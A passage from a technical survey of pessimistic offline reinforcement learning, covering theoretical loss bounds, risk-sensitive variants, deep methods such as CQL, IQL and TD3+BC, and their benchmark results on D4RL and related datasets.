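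where $d^*(s,a)$ is the share of its time that the optimal policy spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, with later steps discounted, and $d_b(s,a)$ is the corresponding share in the data. If the optimal policy produced the data, $C^* = 1$. Like the earlier ratio of action probabilities, $C^*$ can be infinite.

In a bandit (one state and one decision), choosing the action with the highest lower bound gives a loss on the order of $\sqrt{C^*/N}$ for $N$ records. Suppose the behaviour policy takes the best action 1% of the time, so $C^* = 100$. With 10,000 records, $\sqrt{C^*/N} = \sqrt{100/10{,}000} = 0.1$. About 100 of those records are of the best action, and one over the square root of that count is also 0.1. The bound on the loss is therefore the best action's margin, up to constants and logarithms.

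When the current state affects the reward but the action doesn't affect the next state, the loss is on the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{|S|(C^*-1)}{N}} + \frac{|S|}{N}$$

With 100 states and 10,000 records, this is 0.01 for expert data and 0.11 for $C^* = 2$. The learner thus does as well as imitation on expert data, without being given the source of the data. No algorithm has a better worst-case rate.

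For full MDPs with $C^*$ somewhat above 1, the loss is on the order of $\sqrt{|S|C^*/((1-\gamma)^5N)}$. The lower bound has $(1-\gamma)^3$ in place of $(1-\gamma)^5$, so at $\gamma = 0.95$ the two differ by a factor of 400 in the number of records needed to reach a given loss.

Choosing the most common action can work better than pessimism in a bandit whose behaviour policy is already very good. If the behaviour policy picks the best action more than half the time, the error of this rule shrinks exponentially with $N$. Suppose the best action has a mean reward of 0.55 and 80 records, and another has a mean of 0.50 and 20 records. The most common action is then the best one, but the action with the highest lower bound is the wrong choice in about 5% of datasets (for success-or-failure rewards and margins at 90% confidence). Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that the lower-bound rule cannot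 reach the best rate for every $C^*$ unless the quality of the data is known in advance.

### When pessimism protects the existing policy

Rashidinejad and colleagues note that their results also hold for comparisons with policies other than the optimal one. An obvious choice is the behaviour policy $\pi_b$, since the data cover it by construction. Suppose the log contains $K$ runs and the penalty is $\kappa/\sqrt{N_h(s,a)}$ for some constant $\kappa$. The number of records of a pair at step $h$ is roughly $K\,d_{b,h}(s,a)$, where $d_{b,h}(s,a)$ is the probability that the behaviour policy reaches the pair at that step. The average penalty at that step is then about

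$$\sum_{s,a} d_{b,h}(s,a)\,\frac{\kappa}{\sqrt{K\,d_{b,h}(s,a)}} = \frac{\kappa}{\sqrt{K}}\sum_{s,a}\sqrt{d_{b,h}(s,a)} \;\le\; \kappa\sqrt{\frac{|S||A|}{K}}$$

Over $H$ steps, the pessimistic learner loses at most about $2H\kappa\sqrt{|S||A|/K}$ compared with the behaviour policy, so it meets the safe-improvement criterion when the allowed loss $\zeta$ is set to that bound. The bound shrinks as the log grows but never reaches zero.

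To rule out any loss at all, the data must also cover some better policy $c$ well enough that

$$\rho(c) - 2\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_c[\Gamma_h] \;\ge\; \rho(\pi_b)$$

For example, suppose a behaviour policy chooses equally often between two actions with true means of 0.4 and 0.6, so its average is 0.5. With 1,000 records of each action, twice the margin is 0.086 at 90% joint confidence. The learner's choice is then worth at least $0.6 - 0.086 = 0.514$, more than the behaviour policy's average.

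If no such policy exists, a pessimistic learner can do worse than the policy it learned from. Suppose the behaviour policy takes one common action half the time and spreads the other half evenly over 100 rare actions. The common action has a mean reward of 0.5 and each rare action has a mean reward of 0.7, so the behaviour policy averages 0.6. In a log of 1,000 decisions, the common action has 500 records and a lower bound of about 0.41. Each rare action has five records, so its lower bound is only 0.13 even if all five rewards are perfect. The pessimistic learner therefore always takes the common action and averages 0.5, which is 0.1 less than the behaviour policy.

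The log's 1,000 records of the behaviour policy as a whole are plenty to show that the policy is better than the common action. A learner that treats "keep the old policy" as an option would give it a lower bound of about 0.54 and choose it. Standard pessimistic algorithms don't include this option. The same weakness may have contributed to the earlier machine-replacement and CartPole results, where pessimistic algorithms scored below the behaviour policies on the smallest datasets.

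### Pessimism about the starting state

A separate penalty for every state and action can be too cautious, because a single value function may not be able to take the lowest plausible value in every state at once. The box-shaped set of $Q$-values in SAC-N can be too cautious for the same reason.

*Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) avoids this problem by considering whole value functions. For each policy, the learner collects all the functions that are consistent with the Bellman equation on the data and takes the lowest value that any of them assigns to the starting state. It then chooses the policy with the highest such value.

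*OPRIDE* (2026), which uses this method to learn from preferences, gives the loss function that tests for consistency:

$$\mathcal{L}(q, q', \pi) = \sum_{(s,a,r,s') \in \mathcal{D}} \Big( q(s,a) - r - \gamma\, q'(s', \pi) \Big)^2$$

Here $q'(s',\pi)$ is the average of $q'$ over the policy's actions in $s'$. A function $q$ counts as consistent if $\mathcal{L}(q,q,\pi)$ is not much larger than the minimum of $\mathcal{L}(f,q,\pi)$ over all functions $f$. The comparison is necessary because even the true value function has a positive loss when the next state is random.

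The method of Xie and colleagues needs only one main assumption, that applying a Bellman backup to a function in the learner's class gives another function in the class. Methods that subtract a separate penalty for each state and action have no guarantee under this assumption alone. In linear problems with few actions, the method of Xie and colleagues also needs less data than an earlier penalty-based result, by a factor on the order of $d$, the number of features.

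### Why pessimism does not always win

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, question whether pessimism deserves its special status. They study bandits and a family of rules that choose the action with the highest

$$\hat\mu_i + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{N_i}}$$

A negative $\alpha$ gives a pessimistic rule, zero gives the greedy rule, and a positive $\alpha$ gives an optimistic rule, which favours actions with few records. Within a suitable range of $\alpha$, all these rules have a worst-case loss of at most about $1/\sqrt{N_{\min}}$, where $N_{\min}$ is the number of records of the least recorded action. No algorithm can improve on this bound by more than a logarithmic factor, so all three rules are minimax optimal up to that factor.

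The worst case depends on the action with the fewest records. In the example with three actions, two trials of action 3 are too few to tell whether its true mean is 0.9 or 0.2. If it is 0.9, the pessimistic learner loses about 0.3 by choosing action 1. If it is 0.2, the greedy and optimistic learners lose about 0.4 by choosing action 3.

The pessimistic rule does well if the data contain many records of at least one good action. The optimistic rule does well if all the bad actions have many records, since the learner can then rule them out. Xiao and colleagues confirmed both patterns in simulated problems with 100 actions. They also proved that if an algorithm performs optimally in one environment, there is another environment where it loses arbitrarily more than the best algorithm there.

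Xiao and colleagues do find some reasons to prefer pessimism. Suppose five of ten actions, chosen at random, have unlimited records and the other five have one each. The pessimistic rule then has a better upper bound on its loss than the optimistic rule for at least 99.6% of the possible sets of five. This compares bounds rather than actual losses, and real behaviour policies don't choose their favourite actions at random. Pessimism is also optimal by a criterion they propose, which compares a rule's loss in each problem with the difficulty of estimating the best action's value there.

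The optimality results of Rashidinejad and colleagues don't contradict this, because they cover only problems in which the data contain a reasonable number of records of the best action. In such problems, a greedy learner can still choose a poor action because its only record was lucky, a mistake that pessimism prevents. Like SPIBB, pessimism therefore relies on the existing policy being reasonably good.

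### When good coverage of one policy is not enough

Large problems need a function class to represent values, and single-policy coverage may then be insufficient. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) proves that it can be insufficient even when the class contains the optimal $Q$-function and the result of every Bellman backup, and the data cover the optimal policy well.

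In their counterexample, the agent first chooses between actions $u$ and $v$. One gives a reward of 1 with probability $1/2$ and leads to a random state in a large group A. The other gives a reward of 1 with probability $1/2 + \Delta$ and leads to a random state in a large group B. Every state in group A leads to a final state $s_A$, and every state in group B leads to a final state $s_B$. In $s_B$, the agent should take action $z$, which the log contains. In $s_A$, the reward of 1 comes from either $x$ or $y$, and the log contains neither, so the agent can only guess. To avoid $s_A$, the learner has to find out whether $u$ or $v$ leads to group B.

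The function class contains only four functions, and the behaviour policy takes both first actions equally often, so the coverage ratio is at most 2. But the intermediate states all have the same value, so the value functions don't show which group a state belongs to. The learner can either compare the rewards of $u$ and $v$, which takes on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ records, or find an intermediate state that appears in two records, once as the result of $u$ or $v$ and once on the way to a final state. With $|S|$ states, finding one takes on the order of $\sqrt{|S|}$ records, or about a million for a trillion states. The difficulty remains in a longer version of the problem where the log contains complete runs.

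The loss bound for pessimistic value iteration still holds in this example, but it is of little use because the penalties along the optimal policy are large. Most of the intermediate states have no records, and having only four candidate value functions doesn't reduce the penalties. Liu and colleagues conclude that the learner must not only estimate values accurately but also find one policy that does well under every value function that remains plausible. They prove that it can under further conditions, such as a clear gap between the best action and the others, or an objective that penalises distance from a reference policy.

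The guarantee of Xie and colleagues also still holds, because it requires the function class to represent the values of all the policies the learner considers, not just the optimal one. The basic result is that a pessimistic learner does nearly as well as any policy the data cover well. For problems with few enough states to count, this holds without any assumption about function classes.

### Adding a risk measure

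All these results concern the mean return. A risk measure alone can't correct for missing data, such as the overheating absent from the server-room log. But a learner can combine a risk measure, which accounts for the randomness of the return, with a penalty for epistemic uncertainty.

Zhang and others (2024) published a pessimistic algorithm that maximises the entropic risk of the total return in linear MDPs. *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning via Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to all optimized certainty equivalents.

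In the penalised backup, the nested version replaces the average over next states with the risk measure. The static version adds the remaining budget to the state and applies the risk measure once, to the total return. In both versions, the penalty is larger when the utility function $u$ is steeper, because a small error in the estimated probabilities then has a larger effect.

Let $L$ be the steepest slope of $u$ between $-H$ and $H$. Apart from an error due to rounding the budget, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the loss of the static version is at most

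$$H^2 L\,\sqrt{\frac{C^*|S|}{K}}$$

To keep this bound at the same level, the number of runs $K$ must grow in proportion to $L^2$. For 20 steps, this gives the following data requirements:

| Objective | $L$ | Runs needed, relative to the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Mean return | 1 | 1 |
| CVaR, worst 20% | 5 | 25 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 20 | 400 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 21 | 441 |
| Entropic risk, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 7.4 | 55 |
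| Entropic risk, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 22,000 | 490 million |

These are upper bounds, so an algorithm may need much less data in practice. For CVaR, the factor of 400 is probably too high, since the corresponding factor for agents that learn by interaction is about 20. The paper also gives a general lower bound, but for CVaR it is zero at any risk level below $1 - 1/(2H)$, or 97.5% for 20 steps. The proof uses difficult problems with a rare good outcome, which CVaR ignores at these levels, so the lower bound doesn't show how much extra data CVaR needs.

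The evidence is clearer for nested entropic risk. Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk*, study finite MDPs with discounting. Their algorithm gives an action with no records the largest possible penalty, $1/(1-\gamma)$. They prove that in the worst case, any algorithm needs a number of records on the order of at least

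$$\frac{|S|\,C}{(1-\gamma)\,\lambda^2\varepsilon^2}\Big(e^{\lambda/(1-\gamma)} + e^{-\lambda/(1-\gamma)} - 2\Big)$$

to get within $\varepsilon$ of the optimal value, for small enough $\varepsilon$. Here $C$ is a version of $C^*$ that gives less weight to states the optimal policy visits very often. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the expression approaches the known requirement for the mean return. With $\gamma = 0.95$, it is 1.4 times that requirement for $\lambda = 0.1$, 220 times for $\lambda = 0.5$ and about 1.2 million times for $\lambda = 1$.

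The requirement grows so quickly because entropic risk weights each outcome by $e^{-\lambda X}$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, an outcome that is 20 units worse than the usual one gets about 22,000 times the weight. It can dominate the result even if it happens once in 10,000 transitions, and a log with far fewer transitions will probably not contain it.

The upper bound of Bahrami and colleagues has the same exponential form when $\varepsilon$ is small, but is larger by a factor of $1/((1-\gamma)\,d_{\min})$, where $d_{\min}$ is the smallest share of time that the optimal policy spends in any state. If the optimal policy divides its time equally among 100 states and $\gamma = 0.95$, that factor is 2,000. If the optimal policy never visits a state, the bound is infinite.

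## Pessimism with neural networks

In a finite problem, a pessimistic learner can use counts to set its penalties, for example $\kappa/\sqrt{N(s,a)}$. Counts don't work for continuous states, and pseudo-counts need a meaningful distance between states. Most deep offline algorithms therefore use a cruder substitute: how likely the behaviour policy was to take the action, how much several networks' predictions about it differ, or how far it is from the recorded actions.

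### Lowering the values of unrecorded actions

Kumar and others published conservative Q-learning (CQL) in 2020. It adds a penalty to the usual loss for training a $Q$-network:

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\ln \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - \sum_a \pi_b(a \mid s)\,Q(s,a)\Big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s,a}\big[(Q(s,a) - y)^2\big]$$

The averages are over the dataset, $y$ is the target from the Bellman backup, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm is close to the highest action value in the state, so minimising it lowers high values in general. The next term raises the values of the actions the behaviour policy takes. These two effects roughly cancel for common actions, but the penalty only lowers the value of an unrecorded action with a high value.

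In a finite problem, setting the derivative to zero shows where the values settle:

$$Q(s,a) = y(s,a) - \alpha\left(\frac{p(a \mid s)}{\pi_b(a \mid s)} - 1\right), \qquad p(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')}}$$

Suppose two actions both have a target of 1.0, and the behaviour policy takes the first one 90% of the time. With $\alpha = 1$, the learned values are 1.13 and −0.16. The value of the common action is too high, but a policy that chooses actions with probabilities $p$ has an average learned value of 0.85, below the true 1.0.

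The penalty depends on how often the behaviour policy takes an action, not on how many records there are. The two values would be the same after a hundred decisions as after a million, so CQL still undervalues a rare action even when the log has thousands of records of it. Buckman and colleagues found the same weakness in their proximal penalty. The coefficient $\alpha$ is also in units of reward, so a good setting for one task may be poor for another. For example, *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets $\alpha$ to 1 for Adroit, a group of tasks in which a simulated robotic arm handles objects, and to 5 for its other tasks.

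### Taking the lowest of several estimates

The $N$ networks in SAC-N train on the same data but start from different random points. Leaving out a term that encourages random choices, the target for each backup is

$$y = r + \gamma \min_{j = 1, \dots, N} Q_j(s', a')$$

The networks' estimates tend to be close where the data determine the value and to differ elsewhere. If the estimates were independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the lowest of two would be $0.56\sigma$ below the mean on average, the lowest of ten $1.54\sigma$, and the lowest of a hundred $2.51\sigma$. A user can therefore make the learner more cautious by adding networks, but each equal increase in caution takes many more networks than the last. EDAC (An et al., 2021) makes the estimates differ more, with a smaller ensemble, by penalising networks whose values respond to a change of action in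 the same way.

Unlike CQL's penalty, disagreement between networks can shrink as data accumulate. However, networks can agree and still be wrong. Suppose the server-room log contains only fan speeds between 20% and 40%, and the estimated value rises steadily over that range. If all the networks continue the trend, they will agree on a high value for a fan speed of 90%, and taking the minimum will not prevent overestimation.

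### Penalising disagreement between models

Model-based methods train networks to predict the next state and the reward, then train the policy on simulated runs. MOPO, published by Yu and others in 2020, subtracts a penalty from each simulated reward:

$$\tilde{r}(s,a) = \hat{r}(s,a) - \lambda\,U(s,a)$$

There are several ways to measure the uncertainty $U$. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard deviation of the networks' mean predictions. If five networks predict temperatures of 24, 24, 25, 26 and 26 degrees, $U$ is 0.89, and with $\lambda = 0.5$ the reward falls by 0.45.

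MOReL, from the same year, uses a threshold instead. If the models' predictions differ by more than a set amount, the simulated run moves to an absorbing state with a large negative reward:

$$\tilde{r}(s,a) = \begin{cases} \hat{r}(s,a) & \text{if the largest disagreement is within the threshold} \\ -\kappa & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

MOPO thus resembles RaMDP, which lowers rewards gradually, and MOReL resembles R-MIN, which gives every poorly recorded action the worst value.

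Both methods share the weakness of value ensembles, since the models can agree and still be wrong. Small prediction errors also build up over a simulated run, so most model-based methods simulate only a few steps at a time. *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) points out another problem, which affects the published results: earlier model-based methods took the rule for when a run ends, such as when the robot falls over, directly from the real environment's code. An offline user would often have to learn that rule from the data.

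### Staying close to the recorded actions

The remaining methods restrict the policy. TD3+BC, which Fujimoto and Gu introduced in 2021, adds an imitation term to TD3. As Choi and colleagues write it, the policy $\mu(s)$ minimises

$$-w\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\bar{Q}(s, \mu(s))\big] + \mathbb{E}_{s,a}\left[\frac{\lVert \mu(s) - a \rVert^2}{n_a}\right]$$

where $\bar{Q}$ is a rescaled value estimate, $n_a$ is the number of components in the action, and a larger $w$ means less caution. Distance from the recorded actions stands in for uncertainty. If the action is a single number and its value rises with a constant slope $g$, the policy moves $wg/2$ away from the average recorded action, however many records there are.

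Choi and colleagues prove that the imitation term amounts to a penalty on the distance from the mean recorded action in each state. That mean may itself be a bad action. If half the drivers in a log steer left around an obstacle and half steer right, the mean action is to drive straight into it.

Implicit Q-learning (IQL), which Kostrikov and others proposed in 2021, never evaluates an action outside the dataset while it learns values. It trains a state value $V$ and a $Q$-network with two losses:

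$$L_V = \mathbb{E}_{s,a}\Big[\,\big|\eta - \mathbf{1}\{Q(s,a) < V(s)\}\big|\,\big(Q(s,a) - V(s)\big)^2\Big], \qquad L_Q = \mathbb{E}_{s,a,r,s'}\Big[\big(r + \gamma V(s') - Q(s,a)\big)^2\Big]$$

With $\eta = 0.5$, $V$ is the average value of the recorded actions, and a higher $\eta$ gives more weight to the better actions. If a state has two equally common actions with values of 0 and 10, $V$ is 5 for $\eta = 0.5$ and 9 for $\eta = 0.9$, and it never exceeds 10 whatever the value of $\eta$. The policy then imitates the recorded actions, weighting each by $e^{h(Q(s,a) - V(s))}$, where $h$ determines how strongly it favours good actions.

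IQL avoids invented values for untried actions but has no protection against lucky outcomes, because it treats a value estimated from one record the same as one estimated from a thousand. The imitation step limits the damage by tying the policy to how often each action appears in the log. If a log of a million decisions contains two lucky trials of an action whose estimated advantage is 0.4, then with $h = 3$ the weight is about 3.3, and the policy takes the action roughly seven times in a million. This also makes IQL slow to adopt a good action that the behaviour policy rarely takes.

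### Scores on the standard benchmark

Researchers have mostly compared these methods on D4RL, a collection of datasets published in 2020. Its best-known part uses three simulated robots (HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2D) and four kinds of data. "Random" data come from a random policy and "medium" data from a partly trained one. "Medium-replay" data were collected while training the medium policy, and "medium-expert" data combine medium and expert runs. Scores are scaled so that 0 corresponds to a random policy and 100 to an expert.

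The table averages the scores that Ni and colleagues report over the three robots. VIPO is a model-based method from 2025.

| Data | CQL (2020) | MOPO (2020) | EDAC (2021) | VIPO (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 14 | 26 | 23 | 32 |
| Medium-replay | 69 | 87 | 83 | 95 |
| Medium | 63 | 73 | 87 | 94 |
| Medium-expert | 100 | 95 | 111 | 114 |
| All | 62 | 70 | 76 | 84 |

Scores on medium-expert data were close to the expert's from the start, so most of the later progress came from the other three kinds.

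These numbers measure what a method can do with a well-chosen setting. Ni and colleagues follow the usual practice of trying several settings for each dataset, testing the resulting policies in the true environment and reporting the best. An offline user can't run those tests. Jackson and colleagues add that papers tried different numbers of settings and rarely documented how many, so their scores often can't be compared. They cite an earlier study by Kurenkov and Kolesnikov that counted these online tests and concluded that plain imitation did better than all the offline methods.

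In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) trained ten algorithms on 114 datasets. They gave each algorithm a similar tuning budget, usually about 200 settings for each combination of algorithm and dataset. They scored the resulting policies on a scale where 0 is the return of a random policy and 1 is the average return in the dataset.

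No algorithm was best everywhere. ACT, which imitates short sequences of actions, did best overall in continuous control. Simple imitation of the runs with the highest returns did best on Atari games. Neither method uses value estimates. IQL had the highest typical score on data from policies trained by reinforcement learning, and BCQ did best on data from scripted controllers. CQL came last in continuous control but third on Atari. The researchers also ran CQL's original code and got similar results, so a programming error is an unlikely explanation.

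The textbook-style overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends trying imitation first in any offline study. If a more complicated algorithm can't beat it, the data may not contain enough information for a reliable improvement, or the algorithm may be overfitting its value estimates.

### How much the settings matter

Omi and colleagues also compared tuned settings with the defaults of a popular software library, for six algorithms on 25 environments. The interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the scores, was 0.47 with the defaults and 0.93 with full tuning. Settings that had worked well on other environments gave 0.70, so a user who can't test in the target environment could get about half the gain from full tuning. In 92% of combinations of algorithm and dataset, the choice of settings caused more variation than the random seed.

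The settings that control caution are often the most important. In continuous control, CQL's performance was most strongly associated with the threshold for the conservative penalty. The performance of ReBRAC, a refined version of TD3+BC, was most strongly associated with the strength of the imitation term. For HalfCheetah, *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* lists that strength as 0.001 with medium data and 0.01 with medium-expert data. A 2026 paper, *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models*, still sets the imitation coefficient separately for each environment.

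*Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which introduced ReBRAC, reports how well algorithms perform when a user can test only a few policies. On medium data from Hopper, a single policy picked at random from those trained scored an average of 40 for TD3+BC (standard deviation 33), 59 for IQL (5) and 70 for ReBRAC (33). IQL was the most predictable on this dataset, but on medium-replay data its standard deviation was 28, about the same as ReBRAC's. If the user could test three policies on the medium data and keep the best, the averages rose to 67 for TD3+BC, 63 for IQL and 93 for ReBRAC.

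IQL also did well in *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which used default settings throughout to compare how well agents adapted to related tasks from a few examples. IQL was the most robust across environments, CQL was generally about as good, and TD3+BC was usually worse than both.

### High averages and the chance of a loss

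A high benchmark score does not show that a method is unlikely to perform worse than the behaviour policy. D4RL scores are average returns, scaled so that 100 matches an expert rather than the behaviour policy, so a score of 60 could be an improvement on one dataset and a loss on another. Repeated training runs on the same dataset show how much the random seed matters, but not how often other datasets collected the same way would lead to a bad policy.

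The scoring of Omi and colleagues is more informative because the dataset's own average return is 1. They report an "optimality gap", which is the average shortfall below 1. With full tuning, it was 0.27. This measures the size of the losses rather than their frequency, since it could mean that every policy scored 0.73, or that 27% scored 0 and the rest scored at least 1. The interquartile mean gives a rough idea of the frequency. If the middle half of the scores averages 0.93, some of those scores must be below 1, and so must the entire bottom quarter. Thus even after tuning in the true environment, at least a quarter of the combinations of algorithm and environment did worse than the data they learned from. (One of the six algorithms was plain imitation, which isn't designed to do much better than the data.)

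This still depends on which algorithms and datasets the study included, so it is not the probability that a user needs. Estimating that probability means generating many datasets from one behaviour policy and training on each, as Simão and colleagues did in the helicopter experiment. None of the deep-learning comparisons above reports it for CQL, EDAC, MOPO, TD3+BC or IQL.

*Hi-CoLA* (2026) looked at bad outcomes more directly, for buses that can leave a fixed route to pick up passengers. When the researchers replaced a rule-based behaviour policy with one that left the route at random half the time, the CVaR of CQL and TD3+BC fell the most. IQL's fell only slightly, and the researchers suggest that IQL benefited from the wider range of actions in the random data.

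### Deep offline methods with a risk measure

Some algorithms penalise both actions with little data and bad outcomes. O-RAAC (Urpí and others, 2021) extends BCQ. It generates actions similar to those in the dataset, learns a distribution of returns for each, and chooses among them using a risk measure such as CVaR instead of the mean. CODAC (Ma and others, 2021) extends CQL in the same way, and lowers the whole estimated distribution of returns for actions outside the data.

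Both apply the risk measure again in every state, so they can give up the plan with the best static CVaR, as in the earlier gambling example. Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures*, optimise a risk measure of the total return instead. Their method alternates between two steps:

1. Estimate the distribution of returns from the starting state, and use its quantiles to construct a function $h$ that gives extra weight to low returns. For CVaR at level $\tau$, this is $h(x) = b - (b - x)^+/\tau$, where $b$ is the $\tau$-quantile. Other spectral measures use a weighted sum of such functions.
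2. Train the policy to maximise the average of $h$ applied to the total return.

The state also includes the discounted reward so far, $x_t$, and the current discount factor, $c_t = \gamma^t$. If $G$ is the random return from now on, the value of an action is $\mathbb{E}[h(x_t + c_t G)]/c_t$. These two numbers serve the same purpose as the remaining budget in dynamic programming for CVaR. The offline version adds TD3+BC's imitation term to keep the policy near the data. The convergence proofs cover only finite problems in which the agent can collect new data.

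One test used a simulator of HIV treatment in which the drugs' effects vary at random. It has 50 decisions, each setting the doses of two drugs for 20 days. The data came from training an agent until it reached 40% of an expert's performance. Other tests used medium data from the three simulated robots, with random penalties for running too fast or leaning too far. The objective was a weighted average of the mean and the CVaR. Each cell in the table gives the mean score followed by the CVaR, both averaged over five training runs. The CVaR covers the worst 10% of runs for HIV and the worst 20% for the robots.

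| Task | TD3+BC | TD3+BC with static risk measure | IQL | O-RAAC | CODAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment | 72 / 37 | 76 / 44 | 58 / 20 | 35 / 2 | 49 / 11 |
| HalfCheetah | 53 / 43 | 53 / 39 | 58 / 21 | 52 / 19 | 27 / 14 |
| Hopper | 68 / 57 | 54 / 43 | 78 / 67 | 37 / 27 | 38 / 26 |
| Walker2D | 86 / 70 | 89 / 82 | 51 / 4 | 26 / 6 | 6 / 3 |

Ordinary TD3+BC, which ignores risk, had a higher CVaR than O-RAAC and CODAC on all four tasks. Moghimi and Ku acknowledge that part of their method's advantage comes from TD3+BC's strength. Adding the static risk measure raised the CVaR on HIV treatment and Walker2D but lowered it on the other two tasks. They attribute this to the lowest quantiles, which matter most to a cautious agent but have the noisiest estimates because they depend on few samples.

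Risk aversion lowered the mean score in a test on investments in shares, gold and cash. The agents learned from the earliest 80% of a twenty-year price history and traded on the rest. In the test period, TD3+BC had a mean score of 100 and a 20% CVaR of 1. With a weight of 0.2 on the mean and 0.8 on the CVaR, the scores were 85 and 31. Maximising the CVaR alone gave 87 and 33, but the standard deviation of that CVaR across training runs was 41, so a user who trained one policy could easily have got no protection.

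### A Bayesian alternative to penalties

Ni and colleagues argue that penalties can stop an agent from finding out that an unfamiliar action is better. In their simplest example, the agent pulls one of two levers 100 times. In the logged data, lever 0 succeeds 50% of the time and lever 1 is never tried. An ensemble's predictions differ about ten times as much for lever 1 as for lever 0, so with a large enough penalty the agent always pulls lever 0. A Bayesian agent maximises its average return over the plausible environments and remembers what has happened so far. It tries lever 1 a few times and then keeps to whichever lever seems better. It does slightly worse than the cautious agent if lever 1 is bad, and much better if lever 1 is good.

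Their algorithm, NEUBAY, extends this to larger problems. It trains 100 models and treats them as equally plausible. Each simulated run uses one model throughout. The policy has a memory, so it can infer during the run which kind of environment it is in.

Without penalties, the main danger is again that the learner overestimates values. NEUBAY limits this by simulating long runs. After $H$ simulated steps, the target for the value at the start of the run is

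$$\hat{r}_0 + \gamma \hat{r}_1 + \dots + \gamma^{H-1}\hat{r}_{H-1} + \gamma^H Q(\hat{s}_H, \hat{a}_H)$$

The inflated estimates enter mainly through the last term. With $\gamma = 0.99$, that term's weight is 0.95 after 5 steps and 0.08 after 256. NEUBAY stops a run when the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the dataset. In most tasks, at least a quarter of the runs lasted 64 steps or more. A stricter limit, which stopped runs at the level of disagreement that 10% of the records exceed, reduced the average D4RL score for the three robots from 80 to 23.

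NEUBAY therefore still limits how far it trusts the models, even though it doesn't penalise uncertainty. Ni and colleagues also tested what happens when they add a penalty:

| Penalty strength | 0 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL, three robots | 80 | 80 | 80 | 73 | 57 |
| NeoRL, three robots | 65 | 62 | 60 | 58 | 43 |

(NeoRL is a similar benchmark with narrower data.) Strong penalties hurt performance on average but were necessary on some datasets. On medium data from Hopper, adding a penalty raised the score from 54 to 106.

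NEUBAY's results across all 33 datasets depended on coverage. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets and on 5 of 7 medium-quality datasets with moderate coverage. It was among the best on only 3 of 15 datasets with narrow coverage, which is also usual in logs from hospitals and data centres. In AntMaze, where a four-legged robot must navigate a maze, it averaged 29, compared with 65 for the best model-based alternative.

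The Bayesian approach also involves taking risks after deployment. Pulling an unfamiliar lever a few times does little harm, but trying an unfamiliar drug dose a few times may be unacceptable. The approach suits problems where each run is long enough to learn from and early mistakes have minor consequences.

### Where the penalty falls

Another argument is that the amount of pessimism matters less than how it is distributed. If two actions are worth 10 and 8, subtracting 100 from both leaves the choice unchanged, while subtracting 3 from only the first reverses it. *Generalization in offline RL* (Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, 2026) develops this idea for agents that must handle situations absent from the training data.

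Their example is a robot arm that has to reach a central point. During training, the arm's shoulder is at one of four positions around a circle, 90 degrees apart. In the test, it can be anywhere on the circle. Rotation doesn't change the task, so a state and its rotated copies have the same correct values.

Weltevrede and colleagues prove that if the penalties are also the same in the rotated copies, and the best action keeps a large enough lead over the others, the agent will very probably act optimally at every new position, however large the penalties are. They also construct cases where much smaller but uneven penalties leave the agent optimal in training but suboptimal in the test.

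The proofs assume extremely wide neural networks that learn directly from a given set of pessimistic values, and an agent already optimal at the training positions. With ordinary networks, the arm still performed close to the optimum when the even penalties were ten times the highest possible return, but its performance got worse as uneven penalties grew.

In offline learning, the dataset's coverage determines where the penalties fall, so they will usually be uneven. Weltevrede and colleagues recommend training the policy to act consistently in rotated copies of the same state, which gave the best results with both CQL and IQL. This requires knowing the symmetry in advance. The result concerns transfer to new situations and doesn't imply that a heavily penalised learner will match the behaviour policy when its data are poor.

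### One large step or several small ones

Choi and colleagues, who found that TD3+BC's scores collapsed as its imitation term got weaker, also tested a safer way to relax that term. They trained a chain of four policies. The first stays close to the recorded actions, each of the others stays close to the one before it, and only the last is deployed. Each policy gets a quarter of the total allowance for moving away from the data.

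Across nine D4RL datasets, with four training runs on each, the chain made little difference when the total allowance was small. In the middle range, it averaged 80, compared with 42 for ordinary TD3+BC. In the highest range, the averages fell to 41 and 19, so the chain delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it.

The benefit may come mainly from the first policy. It supplies the actions for the Bellman backups and gets only a quarter of the allowance, so the value estimates depend less on unfamiliar actions. Tying all the later policies to the first one instead of to their predecessors hardly changed the average score. This suggests that caution matters most while the learner is estimating values, and that the deployed policy can then move further from the data. Chains were less reliable with IQL's value estimates. On expert data from Hopper and HalfCheetah, a single policy did well at a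 setting where longer chains failed.

### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

Pessimism can also help when the rewards are wrong. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Li and others trained offline algorithms on benchmark data after replacing the true rewards with zeros, random numbers or the negatives of the true rewards. On many of the datasets, the resulting policies still performed well.

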